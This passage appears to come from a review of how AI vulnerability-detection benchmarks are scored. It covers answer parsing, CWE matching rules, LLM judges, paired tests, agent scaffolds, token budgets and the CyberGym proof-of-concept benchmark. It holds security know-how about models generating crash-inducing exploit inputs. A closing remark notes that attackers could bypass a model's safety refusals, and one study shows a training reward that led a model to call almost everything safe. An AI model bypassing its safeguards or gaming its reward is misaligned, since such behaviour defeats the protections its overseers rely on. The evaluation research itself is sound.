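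### When the software misreads the answer

Chat models answer in text, so a benchmark has to extract a verdict from each answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk told each model to begin with a line stating its verdict, which a simple program could read. They then gave the full answers to three other language models and asked them to identify the conclusion of each one. Using these readings instead of the program's changed the typical model's pair-correct rate by only 0.001.

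One large exception was a version of gpt-oss-20b, an open model, with its refusal training removed. It wrote "vulnerable" at the top of almost every answer, even when its analysis contradicted that verdict. Its pair-correct rate was 0.6% when scored by the verdict line and 16 to 18% when scored by the language models. Another large exception was a model that put its verdict in bold type, which the program could not read in 14% of cases. The language models also made scoring errors, such as when Grok 4.3 reported "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty answers.

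A short output limit can cut off an answer before the verdict. With PrimeVul's original limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19% of its answers. On the 90 pairs tested at both limits, its pair-correct rate rose from 6.7% to 8.9% when the limit was raised to 32,768 tokens. The uncertainty range for that change runs from a loss of 2.2 percentage points to a gain of 6.7, so the experiment was far too small to rule out an effect.

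*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), a broader audit from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, found much larger errors when it tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly test security knowledge, often through multiple-choice questions, and do not ask models to find vulnerabilities in code. The sizes of the errors therefore don't carry over to vulnerability detection, but the same mistakes can happen wherever software runs a model and scores its text.

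Berriche and colleagues divide an evaluation into five stages:

1. building the dataset;
2. writing the prompt;
3. running the model;
4. extracting and scoring its answers;
5. combining the scores.

They found 15 recurring kinds of failure across these stages. Four cases show how extreme the effects can be:

| Problem | Model | Score with the problem | Score without it | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
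| Generation stopped at the first line break | Qwen3.6 | 0% | 85.9% | New |
| Five-token limit, below the provider's minimum | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% | New |
| Scorer accepted only an exact match | Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | Saved |
| Scorer left out answers it could not read | Gemma-4 | 100% | 0.2% | Saved |

In the first case, Qwen3.6 began each response with reasoning, and the software cut it off at a line break before it reached an answer. In the second, the provider rejected every request, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% only because letters in the error messages happened to match the right choices. In the last, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so the model scores 100% if unreadable answers are excluded and 0.2% if they count as wrong, but neither figure measures its ability. After Berriche and colleagues fixed how the test ran and read answers,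 Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models through one common set of software. Nine of the models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, which has only 100 questions, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so the order partly reversed. The correlation was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. This comparison used new answers, and the common software involved its own choices, such as letting a language model judge the answers, so they call it a diagnostic tool and do not claim that its scores are correct.

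The two studies have similar typical results, although they seem to disagree about how much the method of extracting answers matters. Berriche and colleagues found a difference of up to 79.7 points between methods, but the median among the affected models was 1.3 points. In both studies, the method has little effect on most models' scores and a very large effect on the few models whose answers have an unexpected format. Testers will probably be suspicious if a capable model scores near zero, but an error that lowers a score by five or ten points is easier to miss.

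### Rules that are too strict

Besides reading the verdict correctly, testers must decide how much of an explanation has to be right. The CORRECT benchmark reports results in both a lenient and a strict mode, but most tests use a single rule.

*Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026) used two rules to score a small Mistral model's answers on 200 short Java samples from the artificial Juliet collection. The strict rule required the exact CWE number. The looser rule also accepted the name of the weakness, which raised recall from 54% to 75% and F1 from 0.57 to 0.67. For one kind of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants commands in a web page, the model was credited with finding 2 of 10 flaws under the strict rule and 9 of 10 under the looser one. The answer key listed CWE-80, a narrow category, so the strict rule counted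 an answer naming its parent, CWE-79, as wrong.

The looser rule has an obvious weakness, since an answer that mentions cross-site scripting only to rule it out also contains the right words.

A model can also lose credit for being more specific than the answer key. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026) trained a model to assign CWE categories to CVE descriptions. In many of its "errors", the model chose a precise category, such as CWE-121 for a stack-based buffer overflow, when the key had the more general CWE-119.

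Some testers accept a direct parent or child of the listed CWE category as correct. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) instead bases the penalty on how far the predicted category is from the listed one in the CWE hierarchy. These rules are fairer, but their scores are not directly comparable with exact-match scores.

More lenient category rules would not help every model. When Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models on recent Linux flaws, only 4.2% of the predicted categories were exactly right. In 86.5% of cases, the model chose a category at the right level of detail but in the wrong branch of the hierarchy, so its answer would still be wrong under a rule that accepts parent and child categories.

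Scoring by exact line can reject a reasonable answer, because a flaw often has several reasonable locations. In `read_name`, a model might point to the `memcpy`, the 16-byte array or the place where the check is missing. If testers take the reference line from the fix, that line may not exist in the vulnerable version, because the programmer added it later. The flaw and the fix may also be in different functions. Ji and colleagues' five-line tolerance in VulnGym handles small differences within a function, but not this last case.

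SecEval, one of the benchmarks in the Qatar audit, gives no credit for a partly correct answer to a question with several correct choices. Its instructions also conflict with the wording of some questions, and eight models picked only one choice on 10 to 33% of them. Those answers scored zero even if the choice was correct.

The same problem comes up in vulnerability detection when a file contains several flaws. For *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues built 20,000 files with zero, one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities each. Besides F1, they report ExactFile, the share of files in which a model identifies every vulnerability correctly. On JavaScript files with one flaw, Mistral-3.2-24B had an F1 of 0.974 and an ExactFile score of 95.8%. With nine flaws, its F1 fell to 0.577 and its ExactFile score fell to 5.2%.

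ExactFile drops partly because each added flaw is another chance to miss one. A model that found each flaw independently 95.8% of the time would find all nine in only 68% of files. But *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that Mistral's recall also fell to about 41%. Its precision stayed near 100%, so its errors were almost all missed flaws. A benchmark with one flaw per file would greatly overestimate how complete this model's reports are. If readers take ExactFile as a measure of usefulness, they will underestimate the model, because a report with eight of nine flaws scores the same as an empty one.

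The size of the drop is uncertain. Pushkar and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite ordinary code to include the chosen flaws, and they describe no check that it added all nine. Any flaw it left out would count as a miss for the tested models. The effect was also less uniform than the later summary suggests. In the earlier version, Llama-3.3-70B's recall on Python rose from 51% with one flaw to 59% with nine. Gupta and colleagues add that some groups of files contain too many flaws of the same category, which inflates scores.

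**Unlisted flaws.** An answer key built from one CVE lists one flaw, but the code may contain others. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) counted warnings in known vulnerable files as false positives if they did not match the recorded flaw, while acknowledging that some might be real. Pushkar and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring penalises a model for finding a genuine bug that was in the code from the start. This scoring lowers thorough models' results most, because they are the most likely to find unrecorded flaws.

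Li, Yu and Wang (2026) chose the opposite rule in *From SFT to RL*. They count repaired code as correctly cleared unless the model reports the flaw that the programmer fixed, even if it reports some other flaw. They call the resulting precision an upper bound. Under this rule, a model could invent some other flaw in every repaired function without any of those reports counting as a false positive.

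The scoring rule can greatly change a model's results. Under Li and colleagues' rule, a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained reported the target flaw in both versions of only 5% of pairs. When Cichoń and Dmitruk tested a released version of the same model using only yes-or-no verdicts, it flagged both versions in 93% of pairs. The scoring rule does not explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different pairs and Li and colleagues also supplied surrounding code. Under either rule, a user of the model would still have to read all those alarms.

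### Right label, wrong reason

The most lenient common scoring rule gives full credit for the right label, whatever the explanation. *Beyond True or False* includes a report in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a function vulnerable but pointed to the wrong line. The real flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model called "good practice". A programmer who relied on the model's report would have changed harmless code and left the flaw in place.

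Models often reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* compared ten models' explanations with reference explanations for 114 CVEs and found that, on average, 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. Some results were much worse. With a basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

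Li and colleagues measured the effect by re-scoring 400 saved answers from Qwen3-4B, a small model, by three rules:

| Rule | Answers counted as right | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Label says "vulnerable" | 138 | 34.5% |
| Category matches, or is a direct parent or child | 16 | 4% |
| Explanation gives the true cause | about 15 | about 4% |

The last row follows from the published percentages. The category rule is a poor substitute for checking explanations because only about seven answers pass both rules, even though the totals are almost equal. Nine of the 16 answers with a matching category gave an unrelated cause, while about eight answers with the wrong category gave the true one. These errors roughly cancel out here, but they may not for another model.

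Newer models have the same problem. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 on 64 pairs involving use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The models' verdicts were right 46 to 60% of the time, but they correctly identified the type of flaw in only 3 to 16% of cases. The second range could be too low, because some of the rejected answers may have named a closely related weakness. The test also covered only one type of flaw and showed the models only a small part of each program.

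Requiring models to identify the right cause can also reveal differences between them that don't show up in yes-or-no scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that frontier models score within four to six points of much smaller ones in the published pair results for JitVul and PairVul. When Li and colleagues required the right cause, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22.5% of pairs right and Qwen3-4B got 7.5%.

A loose scoring rule does more damage when developers also use it in training. Li and colleagues rewarded a model for correct labels, and it ended up worse than before the training because the reward also reinforced lucky guesses. When they instead rewarded the model for naming the right type of flaw, it learned to call almost everything safe because that was much easier.

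### Language models as judges

Experts can't read every explanation in a large test, so researchers often ask another language model to compare each one with a description of the real flaw. Some of these judges are too lenient. Li and colleagues checked 400 judgements by hand and found that GPT-4.1 mini had accepted 59 wrong answers. In most of these, the tested model had named a similar type of flaw but explained it incorrectly. If only about 15 of the 400 answers were right, as in the re-scoring experiment, this judge would have raised the score roughly fivefold.

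Hu and colleagues give an example of a judge repeating the tested model's mistake. An out-of-date comment in the code suggested that a function had released some memory. The tested model relied on the comment and reported a use-after-free at the next step, though the real one came several lines later. The judge also relied on the comment and accepted the explanation.

Better judges make far fewer mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B made one error in Li and colleagues' 400 cases. In Liu and Böhme's evaluation, the judge agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 findings and was too strict on the other two. Liu and Böhme also checked every finding the judge accepted and found one mistake. *Beyond True or False* used GPT-5 as a judge, and a manual check of 400 judgements found errors in 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances. A good judge may therefore lower scores slightly.

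Agreement rates of 95% or more can overstate a judge's accuracy. Most of Qwen3-4B's answers called the vulnerable code safe, and any competent judge can reject those. Plausible explanations with one wrong step are harder to judge, and a random sample from a weak model contains few of them. Hu and colleagues report that their method, which makes the model record each memory operation in a fixed format, exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that ordinary judges missed. Testers can avoid judging explanations by running the program, although a differential check also produces errors.

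### Is the paired test too strict?

The audits found that whether a function is vulnerable often depends on the surrounding code. Suppose a careful reader sees a function without that code and estimates a 90% chance that it is vulnerable. The reader then sees the repaired version, where the fix removes one danger but the callers might create another, and lowers the estimate to 60%. If the reader flags everything above 50%, they flag both versions and the pair counts as a failure, even though they understood what the fix did.

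The table of seven models contains some evidence that this happens. When Opus gave the two versions in a pair different verdicts, it correctly identified the vulnerable one 90% of the time. The figure was 87% for Grok 4.3 and 85% for GPT-5.2, but only 65% for Qwen3-8B. The strongest models' low pair-correct rates come mainly from flagging both versions. These accuracy figures cover only 13 to 32% of the pairs, though, and the models' confidence may have been much lower on the rest.

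A fairer test would check whether a model rates the vulnerable version of a function as riskier than the other version. Cichoń and Dmitruk tried this with six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked whether each function was vulnerable and recorded the probability each model gave to "yes". The vulnerable version got the higher probability in only 45 to 55% of pairs, which is about the rate expected from guessing. An overly strict threshold was therefore not the main reason these small models failed. Nobody has run this test on the large models.

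They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). The probe ranked the vulnerable version as riskier in 81 to 82% of pairs. On the same scale, the models' written verdicts scored 50 to 57%.

Code length offers a simpler explanation for much of the result than the idea that the models encode the right answer but don't give it. Fixes usually add code, and a rule that labels the shorter version vulnerable is right about 90% of the time. On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the typical probe still scored 78%, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. On 125 pairs where the fix removed code, it scored only 55%. The probe had therefore mostly learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not test whether the models use this information when they classify code.

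The probe shows that the text of the functions contains usable clues about which version is the repaired one. Those clues are not enough to determine whether either version is safe in its program, which is what a detector must judge in the paired test. Label noise is a smaller problem, because reproduced crashes support the labels of half of the 1,000 pairs, and even if 10% of the pairs were mislabeled, a perfect detector would still get about 90% of them correct.

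The paired test is probably too strict a measure of how well strong models understand code, and a low pair-correct rate on isolated functions is weak evidence that they would fail given the whole program. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that looks only for an added length check will pass many pairs without determining whether the check does anything. Nobody has measured how many of these pairs human experts could get right from the functions alone, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

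## What models do when given context, tools and time

A human analyst who suspects a function is vulnerable can read the functions it calls, look up its callers, run the program and return to it the next day. Most of the tests described so far give a model none of these options. The audits found that it is rarely possible to tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable, so a low score may reflect what the testers withheld more than the model's ability. Researchers have therefore retested models with added context, tools or time. Scores usually rise, but the added help sometimes reveals part of the answer.

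### A fix that depends on another function

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, illustrate the problem with CVE-2017-7875, an out-of-bounds write in C code that joins short pieces of text into a long message. Each piece has up to 12 characters. Reduced to its essentials, the code works like this:

```c
static unsigned short len = 0;   /* the fix changes this to size_t */

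len += strlen(piece);
message = erealloc(message, len + 1);
strcat(message, piece);
```

An `unsigned short` cannot hold a number above 65,535. After 5,461 full pieces, `len` is 65,532. The next piece should bring it to 65,544, but the value wraps round to 8. The program then shrinks the message's memory to 9 bytes, and `strcat` writes the new piece far past its end. The programmer fixed this by giving `len` a larger type.

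To decide whether the fixed version is safe, you have to know what `erealloc` does. C's standard function for resizing memory, `realloc`, returns an empty pointer if it fails, and passing an empty pointer to `strcat` crashes the program. But `erealloc` is a helper that belongs to the project:

```c
void *erealloc(void *ptr, size_t n) {
    void *p = realloc(ptr, n);
    if (p == NULL)
        eprintf("realloc failed");   /* prints the message, then exits */
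    return p;
}
```

Because `eprintf` ends the program, `strcat` never receives an empty pointer. The decisive line is thus two calls away from the function under test.

When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o only the fixed function, it answered that the code was vulnerable because `erealloc` might fail. A benchmark would count this as a false positive, though the same possibility would have worried a careful human reader. They then showed GPT-4o the vulnerable version together with the helpers. It again answered "vulnerable", which was the right label, but the reason it gave was that an incoming piece might be shorter than 12 bytes, which the rest of the program rules out. Missing context would make the model's score misleading in both cases, too low in the first and too high in the second.

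### How CORRECT supplies the context

Li and colleagues built the CORRECT benchmark to remove both kinds of error. It contains 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from 364 projects, covering 99 CWEs. They checked 50 pairs by hand and found 98% of the labels correct. For each pair, they proceed as follows:

1. Software traces which statements influence the flawed lines and which statements those lines influence. Programmers call this slicing.
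2. It collects the functions called along the way, down to two levels, along with type definitions and global variables. Two levels are just enough to reach `eprintf`.
3. The researchers keep the context that is the same before and after the fix, and give it to the model with each version. It averages about 13,000 tokens, compared with 1,600 for the function-level code.
4. The prompt names the true CWE, marks the lines on the slice with the comment "//potential" and tells the model to consider only those lines and the related parameters.
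5. GPT-4o acts as judge and compares the model's explanation with the CVE description and the fix. Its judgements were right in 91 of 99 cases that the researchers checked.

In the main experiment, 13 models judged 400 of the pairs in four settings:

| Setting | Context supplied | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | No | The yes-or-no label |
| Context only | Yes | The yes-or-no label |
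| Lenient mode | Yes | Naming the real flaw in the vulnerable version and not reporting it in the fixed one |
| Strict mode | Yes | The same, but after an unrelated alarm on fixed code the model must look again, up to four times |

When given only the function, most models were 50 to 55% accurate, about the same as guessing. In strict mode, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% and got 37% of pairs right, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

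The published rates also imply that R1 reported the flaw in both versions of about 10% of the pairs, and only in the fixed version of about 3%. In the remaining half of the pairs, it did not identify the flaw in either version.

### Did context or scoring raise the scores?

Li and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated language models because they left out context. Their argument rests mainly on the jump from the function-only setting to strict mode, but the scoring rule changed along with the context. An invented model shows how much a rule can do by itself. Suppose it gives these answers on 100 pairs:

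| | Names the real flaw | Reports only something else | Reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Fixed version | 10 | 80 | 10 |

If only the label counts, the model is right on 90 vulnerable functions and 10 fixed ones, for an accuracy of 50%. In lenient mode, the same answers, with no added context, are right on 50 vulnerable functions and 90 fixed ones, for an accuracy of 70%.

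The higher figure is arguably fairer, because this model usually detects when the flaw is gone. If so, the earlier tests underestimated the model by scoring only labels, which is a separate problem from leaving out the callees. Comparing the first two settings isolates the effect of context when only labels are scored. None of the four settings tests isolated functions and also scores the explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much context adds when the explanation counts.

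The context also contains hints that no analyst would have. Li and colleagues slice the code with knowledge of the flaw, so the model receives the relevant helpers without thousands of irrelevant ones. The input also identifies the suspect lines and the type of flaw to look for. For `read_name` from the first section, this would be like marking the `memcpy` line and asking about out-of-bounds writes.

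Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025), in *QuiLL*, object to benchmarks of this kind because real analysts do not know in advance whether a flaw exists or what type it is. They tested five older models without naming the type, and the models detected flaws poorly with a plain prompt. Their sample of 15 vulnerabilities is too small to show how much withholding the type mattered.

CORRECT supplies the functions that the suspect code calls, but not its callers, which an analyst would have. Li and colleagues say that no existing method can reliably extract the conditions that callers guarantee, so they only mark which parameters matter. It would still be impossible to tell whether `read_name` is vulnerable.

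Even with the suspect lines marked, R1 found only about half of the flaws. Its precision was near 0.8, though warnings about unrelated problems in fixed code did not count as false alarms. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's: early 2025 models could recognise many flaws better than chance when shown the right lines, and tests that scored labels on isolated functions had hidden this.

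Function-only tests also hid differences between models. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well on them as R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but larger models were clearly better in strict mode. The best F1 varied by type of flaw, from 0.71 for incorrect calculations to 0.40 for incorrect comparisons, though the comparison category had only ten pairs.

### More thinking about the same text

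Li and colleagues also gave models more time to reason about the code they already had. The o3-mini model gained less than five points of accuracy when it used five times as many tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model gained at most three points from longer reasoning, then lost them because it reported fewer and fewer real flaws. Taking a majority vote over several separate answers avoided most of that decline.

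Some of R1's mistakes show why more reasoning can backfire. Li and colleagues examined 21 fixed functions on which R1 raised a false alarm but DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning training, did not. R1 overlooked the fix in only two of them. In the other 19, it noticed the fix but wrongly judged it insufficient, and in six of those it first reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Li and colleagues infer that models can usually tell the vulnerable and fixed versions apart, but the sample cannot establish this because it excludes every function that misled both models.

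### Letting the model fetch the code

A model can't work out what `erealloc` does without seeing its code, however long it thinks, but an agent can open that code. In *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, Yildiz, Teo and colleagues compared agents with plain prompting on JitVul, which contains 879 pairs derived from PrimeVul. With plain prompting, the model sees only the function. Another version automatically adds the five callers and callees whose text is most similar to the function's. The agent instead has three tools, which list a function's callers, list the functions it calls, and show the code of any function the agent names.

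These are GPT-4o's pair-correct rates with three kinds of prompt:

| Method | Basic prompt | "Step by step" | Step by step, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 1.0% | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| Function and five related ones | 1.0% | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| Agent with tools | 17.6% | 19.1% | 18.9% |

With the best prompt for each method, the agent leads the plain model by only 1.5 points. With the basic prompt, the agent appears much better, but asking the plain model to work step by step improves results nearly as much as using the agent, without extra code. An agent has to reason between its tool calls, so much of its advantage probably comes from reasoning before it answers.

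GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, benefited more. Its best agent got 20.2% of pairs right. Its best result with only the function was 11.8%, and adding the five related functions lowered that to 7.3%. Yildiz and colleagues suspect that code chosen by textual similarity includes too much irrelevant material, whereas the agent picks what it needs.

F1 would have given the opposite ranking. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66 on single functions, where it flagged nearly everything, and 58 as an agent. The pair-correct rate may exaggerate the agents' gains, though. Yildiz and colleagues note that reversed pairs usually became more common along with correct ones, so the net improvement was probably smaller. Both models are also old now, and the agents could look up only three kinds of information, which gave them far fewer options than a current coding agent has.

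### Judging a function and finding it

In all these experiments, somebody had already chosen the function. Suppose an invented agent judges functions correctly 55% of the time in isolation and 80% of the time when it can read the surrounding code. Left to search a large program, it opens the vulnerable function in 30% of its attempts, and it recognises the flaw in 80% of those. Three tests of this agent would give very different results:

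| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Function without the repository | 55% |
| Function with the repository | 80% |
| Repository without the function | 24% |

The 55% score underestimates the agent's judgement because the test withholds evidence that a real user would let it read. The 80% score measures the agent's judgement fairly but greatly overstates what it would find on its own. An agent with the same judgement but better search would score the same on the first two tests.

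Tests that leave the search to the agent differ in how much they tell it. In VulnGym, the advisory text tells it roughly what the flaw is. Ji and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on the 31 advisories with the longest paths from the attacker's input to the damage. An advisory counts as solved if the agent locates both ends of at least one such path. The numbers solved were:

| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
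|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniSWE | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The best combination of model and scaffold solved 23% of these advisories. DeepSeek did more than twice as well in OpenHands as in Claude Code, while GLM did only half as well in OpenHands, so a test with a single scaffold could have put either model ahead. With only 31 cases, some of these differences may be chance. But GLM's weaker result in OpenHands has a visible cause, since about two in five of its failures there contained no usable finding. Those failures are little evidence of how well it understands code.

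Ji and colleagues also supplied parts of the answer to see which step was hard. When they gave agents the input's entry point, the best agent found the exact location of 30% of the dangerous operations. When they gave the dangerous operation instead, the best agent found 19% of the entry points. When they gave both, the paths agents traced between them still matched the reference poorly. Some of the mismatches may be valid alternative routes, but the results suggest that locating the relevant code was not the agents' only weakness.

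A bug description can make a test much easier if the model only has to find the flaw. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran small models on ten CyberGym tasks, which include a description of the bug. In almost every run they examined, including failed ones, the agent named the vulnerable function and correctly explained the flaw. The failures came when the agent tried to turn that explanation into a working proof-of-concept (PoC) input. Scoring only the PoC would therefore underestimate how well these models find a flaw once it has been described to them.

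Agents do far worse when given only a CWE. In 38% of the tasks in Priyanshu and colleagues' localisation benchmark, none of the 27 models found a correct file. The GPT-5.5 configuration that ranked first also reported vulnerable files in 72% of the repaired repositories. Tasks were easier when a repository's code was concentrated in a few large files, which an agent can reach with fewer commands.

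### Debuggers and repeated attempts

Testers can also let a model run the program and try again. Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, gave an early demonstration. They used CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta that contains small artificial programs with deliberate flaws. In the original tests, the model read a program and had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, with an input that would exploit or crash it.

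Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter for building inputs and a debugger for watching the program run. It could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and software checked whether an input had worked. These are the scores on the buffer overflow tests, where 1.00 is perfect:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
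|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Google reported that Naptime improved GPT-4 Turbo's score by up to 20 times, from the 0.05 that Meta had published to 1.00, but Meta's figure was for one attempt and Google's was for at least ten. Naptime raised the score about 35-fold when both had one attempt, and fivefold when both had 20. Without Naptime, repeated attempts earned only partial credit, when a model happened to guess an input of roughly the right length.

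On the harder memory corruption tests, the reported top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but much less of the gain came from the tools. The original test had underestimated GPT-4 Turbo, whose score for a single attempt with the original prompt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when the researchers added software that reliably detects memory errors. Many of the programs also had an unintended flaw that was far easier to trigger than the intended one, and this inflated the improved result. After Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, Naptime's best score with GPT-4 Turbo fell to 0.55, against 0.32 for the same number of attempts with the original prompt.

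It is fair here to count 20 attempts as a success if any one of them works, because running the program shows which input worked. If a model gives 20 different opinions about a function and nobody can check them, a correct one among them doesn't help the user.

### What a larger budget buys

Recent agents can benefit from far more than 16 steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has measured how their results change with the number of tokens they may use. Its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), written with the security company Irregular, reported that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added five points, a model would score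 about 22 points lower on a test capped at 2.5 million tokens than on one capped at 50 million.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden text. When an agent's working memory filled up, software replaced the older part of its record with a summary so that it could continue. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, where the test ended.

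If a model's score is still rising as its token budget grows, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts scores into time horizons. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the hardest ones first. The cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones.

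These tasks involve breaking into systems, and the agents could tell immediately when they had succeeded. The gains may be smaller for an agent that reads source code and never finds out whether its suspicions are right. Even when a computer can check the answer, more tokens do not always help. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual token budget and gained only 0.3 points. AISI also acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

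Still, the figures cast doubt on any search benchmark with a tight limit. Priyanshu and colleagues allowed 15 commands per task, and their most expensive run cost $141 for 500 tasks, or about 28 cents each. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. On the 15-command benchmark, setting GPT-5.5 to its highest reasoning effort raised its F1 only from 0.221 to 0.229, as one would expect if it could not open any more files. Nobody has published how scores on that benchmark change with the limit, so we don't know how much of the low score comes from it.

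### Weak test or weak model?

A low score shows weak elicitation if the testers failed to draw out an ability the model has. The clearest sign is a large rise in score after a small change to the test. In Naptime, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 after 20 attempts. Its score rose to 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, which the original instructions had not mentioned. Elicitation is also weak when answers break off or arrive in a form the scorer can't read. In the paired tests, for example, a short output limit cut off GPT-5.2's verdicts.

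A time limit can have a similar effect. García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled CyberGym's usual one-hour limit because it stopped slower models more often. With the shorter limit, their results would partly have measured hardware speed.

A low score is stronger evidence that a model is weak if it stays low after the testers have improved the prompt, tried several scaffolds and raised the budget until further increases make no difference. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.5's results stopped improving well before the limit of 100 million tokens. Later models got much further under nearly the same conditions, so the task was possible and the scaffold workable. Sonnet 4.5 most likely stalled because it was not capable enough.

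A flat curve alone is weaker evidence because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, it can also result from a cap on turns, poor handling of long records or giving the agent no chance to correct itself. When every model fails a task, as happened on 38% of Priyanshu and colleagues' tasks, the budget and the answer key are as suspect as the models.

A low score may also reflect a model's safety training. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.048 on the localisation benchmark, half that of the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect safety training is the reason, since OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-5 as more cautious about security work that could also help attackers. If so, the score fairly predicts how the model would perform for a defender who meets the same refusals, but it underestimates what an attacker could do after bypassing them.

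## Benchmarks that run the program

Many of the problems so far come from having to judge what a model writes about code. Testers can avoid this by asking the model for an input that crashes the program, called a proof of concept (PoC), and running the program on it.

If the callers of `read_name` reject long names, a packet with an overlong name never reaches the copy and doesn't cause a crash, so nobody has to decide from the function alone whether it is vulnerable. The result also doesn't depend on whether the model calls the flaw CWE-119 or CWE-787, or whether it identifies the `memcpy` or the missing check as the cause. A model gains very little by guessing, because flagging every function doesn't produce an input that crashes the program.

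The tester still has to decide whether the crash came from the right flaw, and most of the errors in these benchmarks arise there.

### How CyberGym works

CyberGym contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 C and C++ projects. Wang and colleagues took them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and records the ones that cause crashes. An overflow of a few bytes often does no visible damage, so OSS-Fuzz builds the programs with sanitizers, which add checks around risky operations and stop the program with an error report when a check fails.

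Each task came about in four steps:

1. Take a crashing input that OSS-Fuzz recorded and search the project's commits for the first one after which the input no longer causes a crash.
2. Build the program as it stood before and after that fix.
3. Have GPT-4.1 rewrite the commit message as a description of the flaw. Drop the task if the message is too vague or covers several fixes.
4. Run the recorded input on both versions to confirm that only the older one crashes.

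The benchmark has four levels, and each gives the agent everything from the level before plus something new:

| Level | New information |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable source code |
| 1 | A written description of the flaw |
| 2 | The report of the recorded crash, with the functions and lines involved |
| 3 | The fix and the repaired source code |

Most published scores are for Level 1. The agent can test as many inputs on the vulnerable program as its budget allows. The testers then run the agent's PoC on both versions for the differential check.

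The median description has 24 words, but it usually gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. This saves a lot of searching, since the median program has nearly 390,000 lines. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9.4% of the flaws at Level 1 and 3.5% at Level 0.

### From 18% to more than 80%

In Wang and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4 got the best score on the full set, 17.9%, using the OpenHands scaffold at Level 1. On a random sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 22.0% when it reasoned at length and 7.7% when it hardly reasoned.

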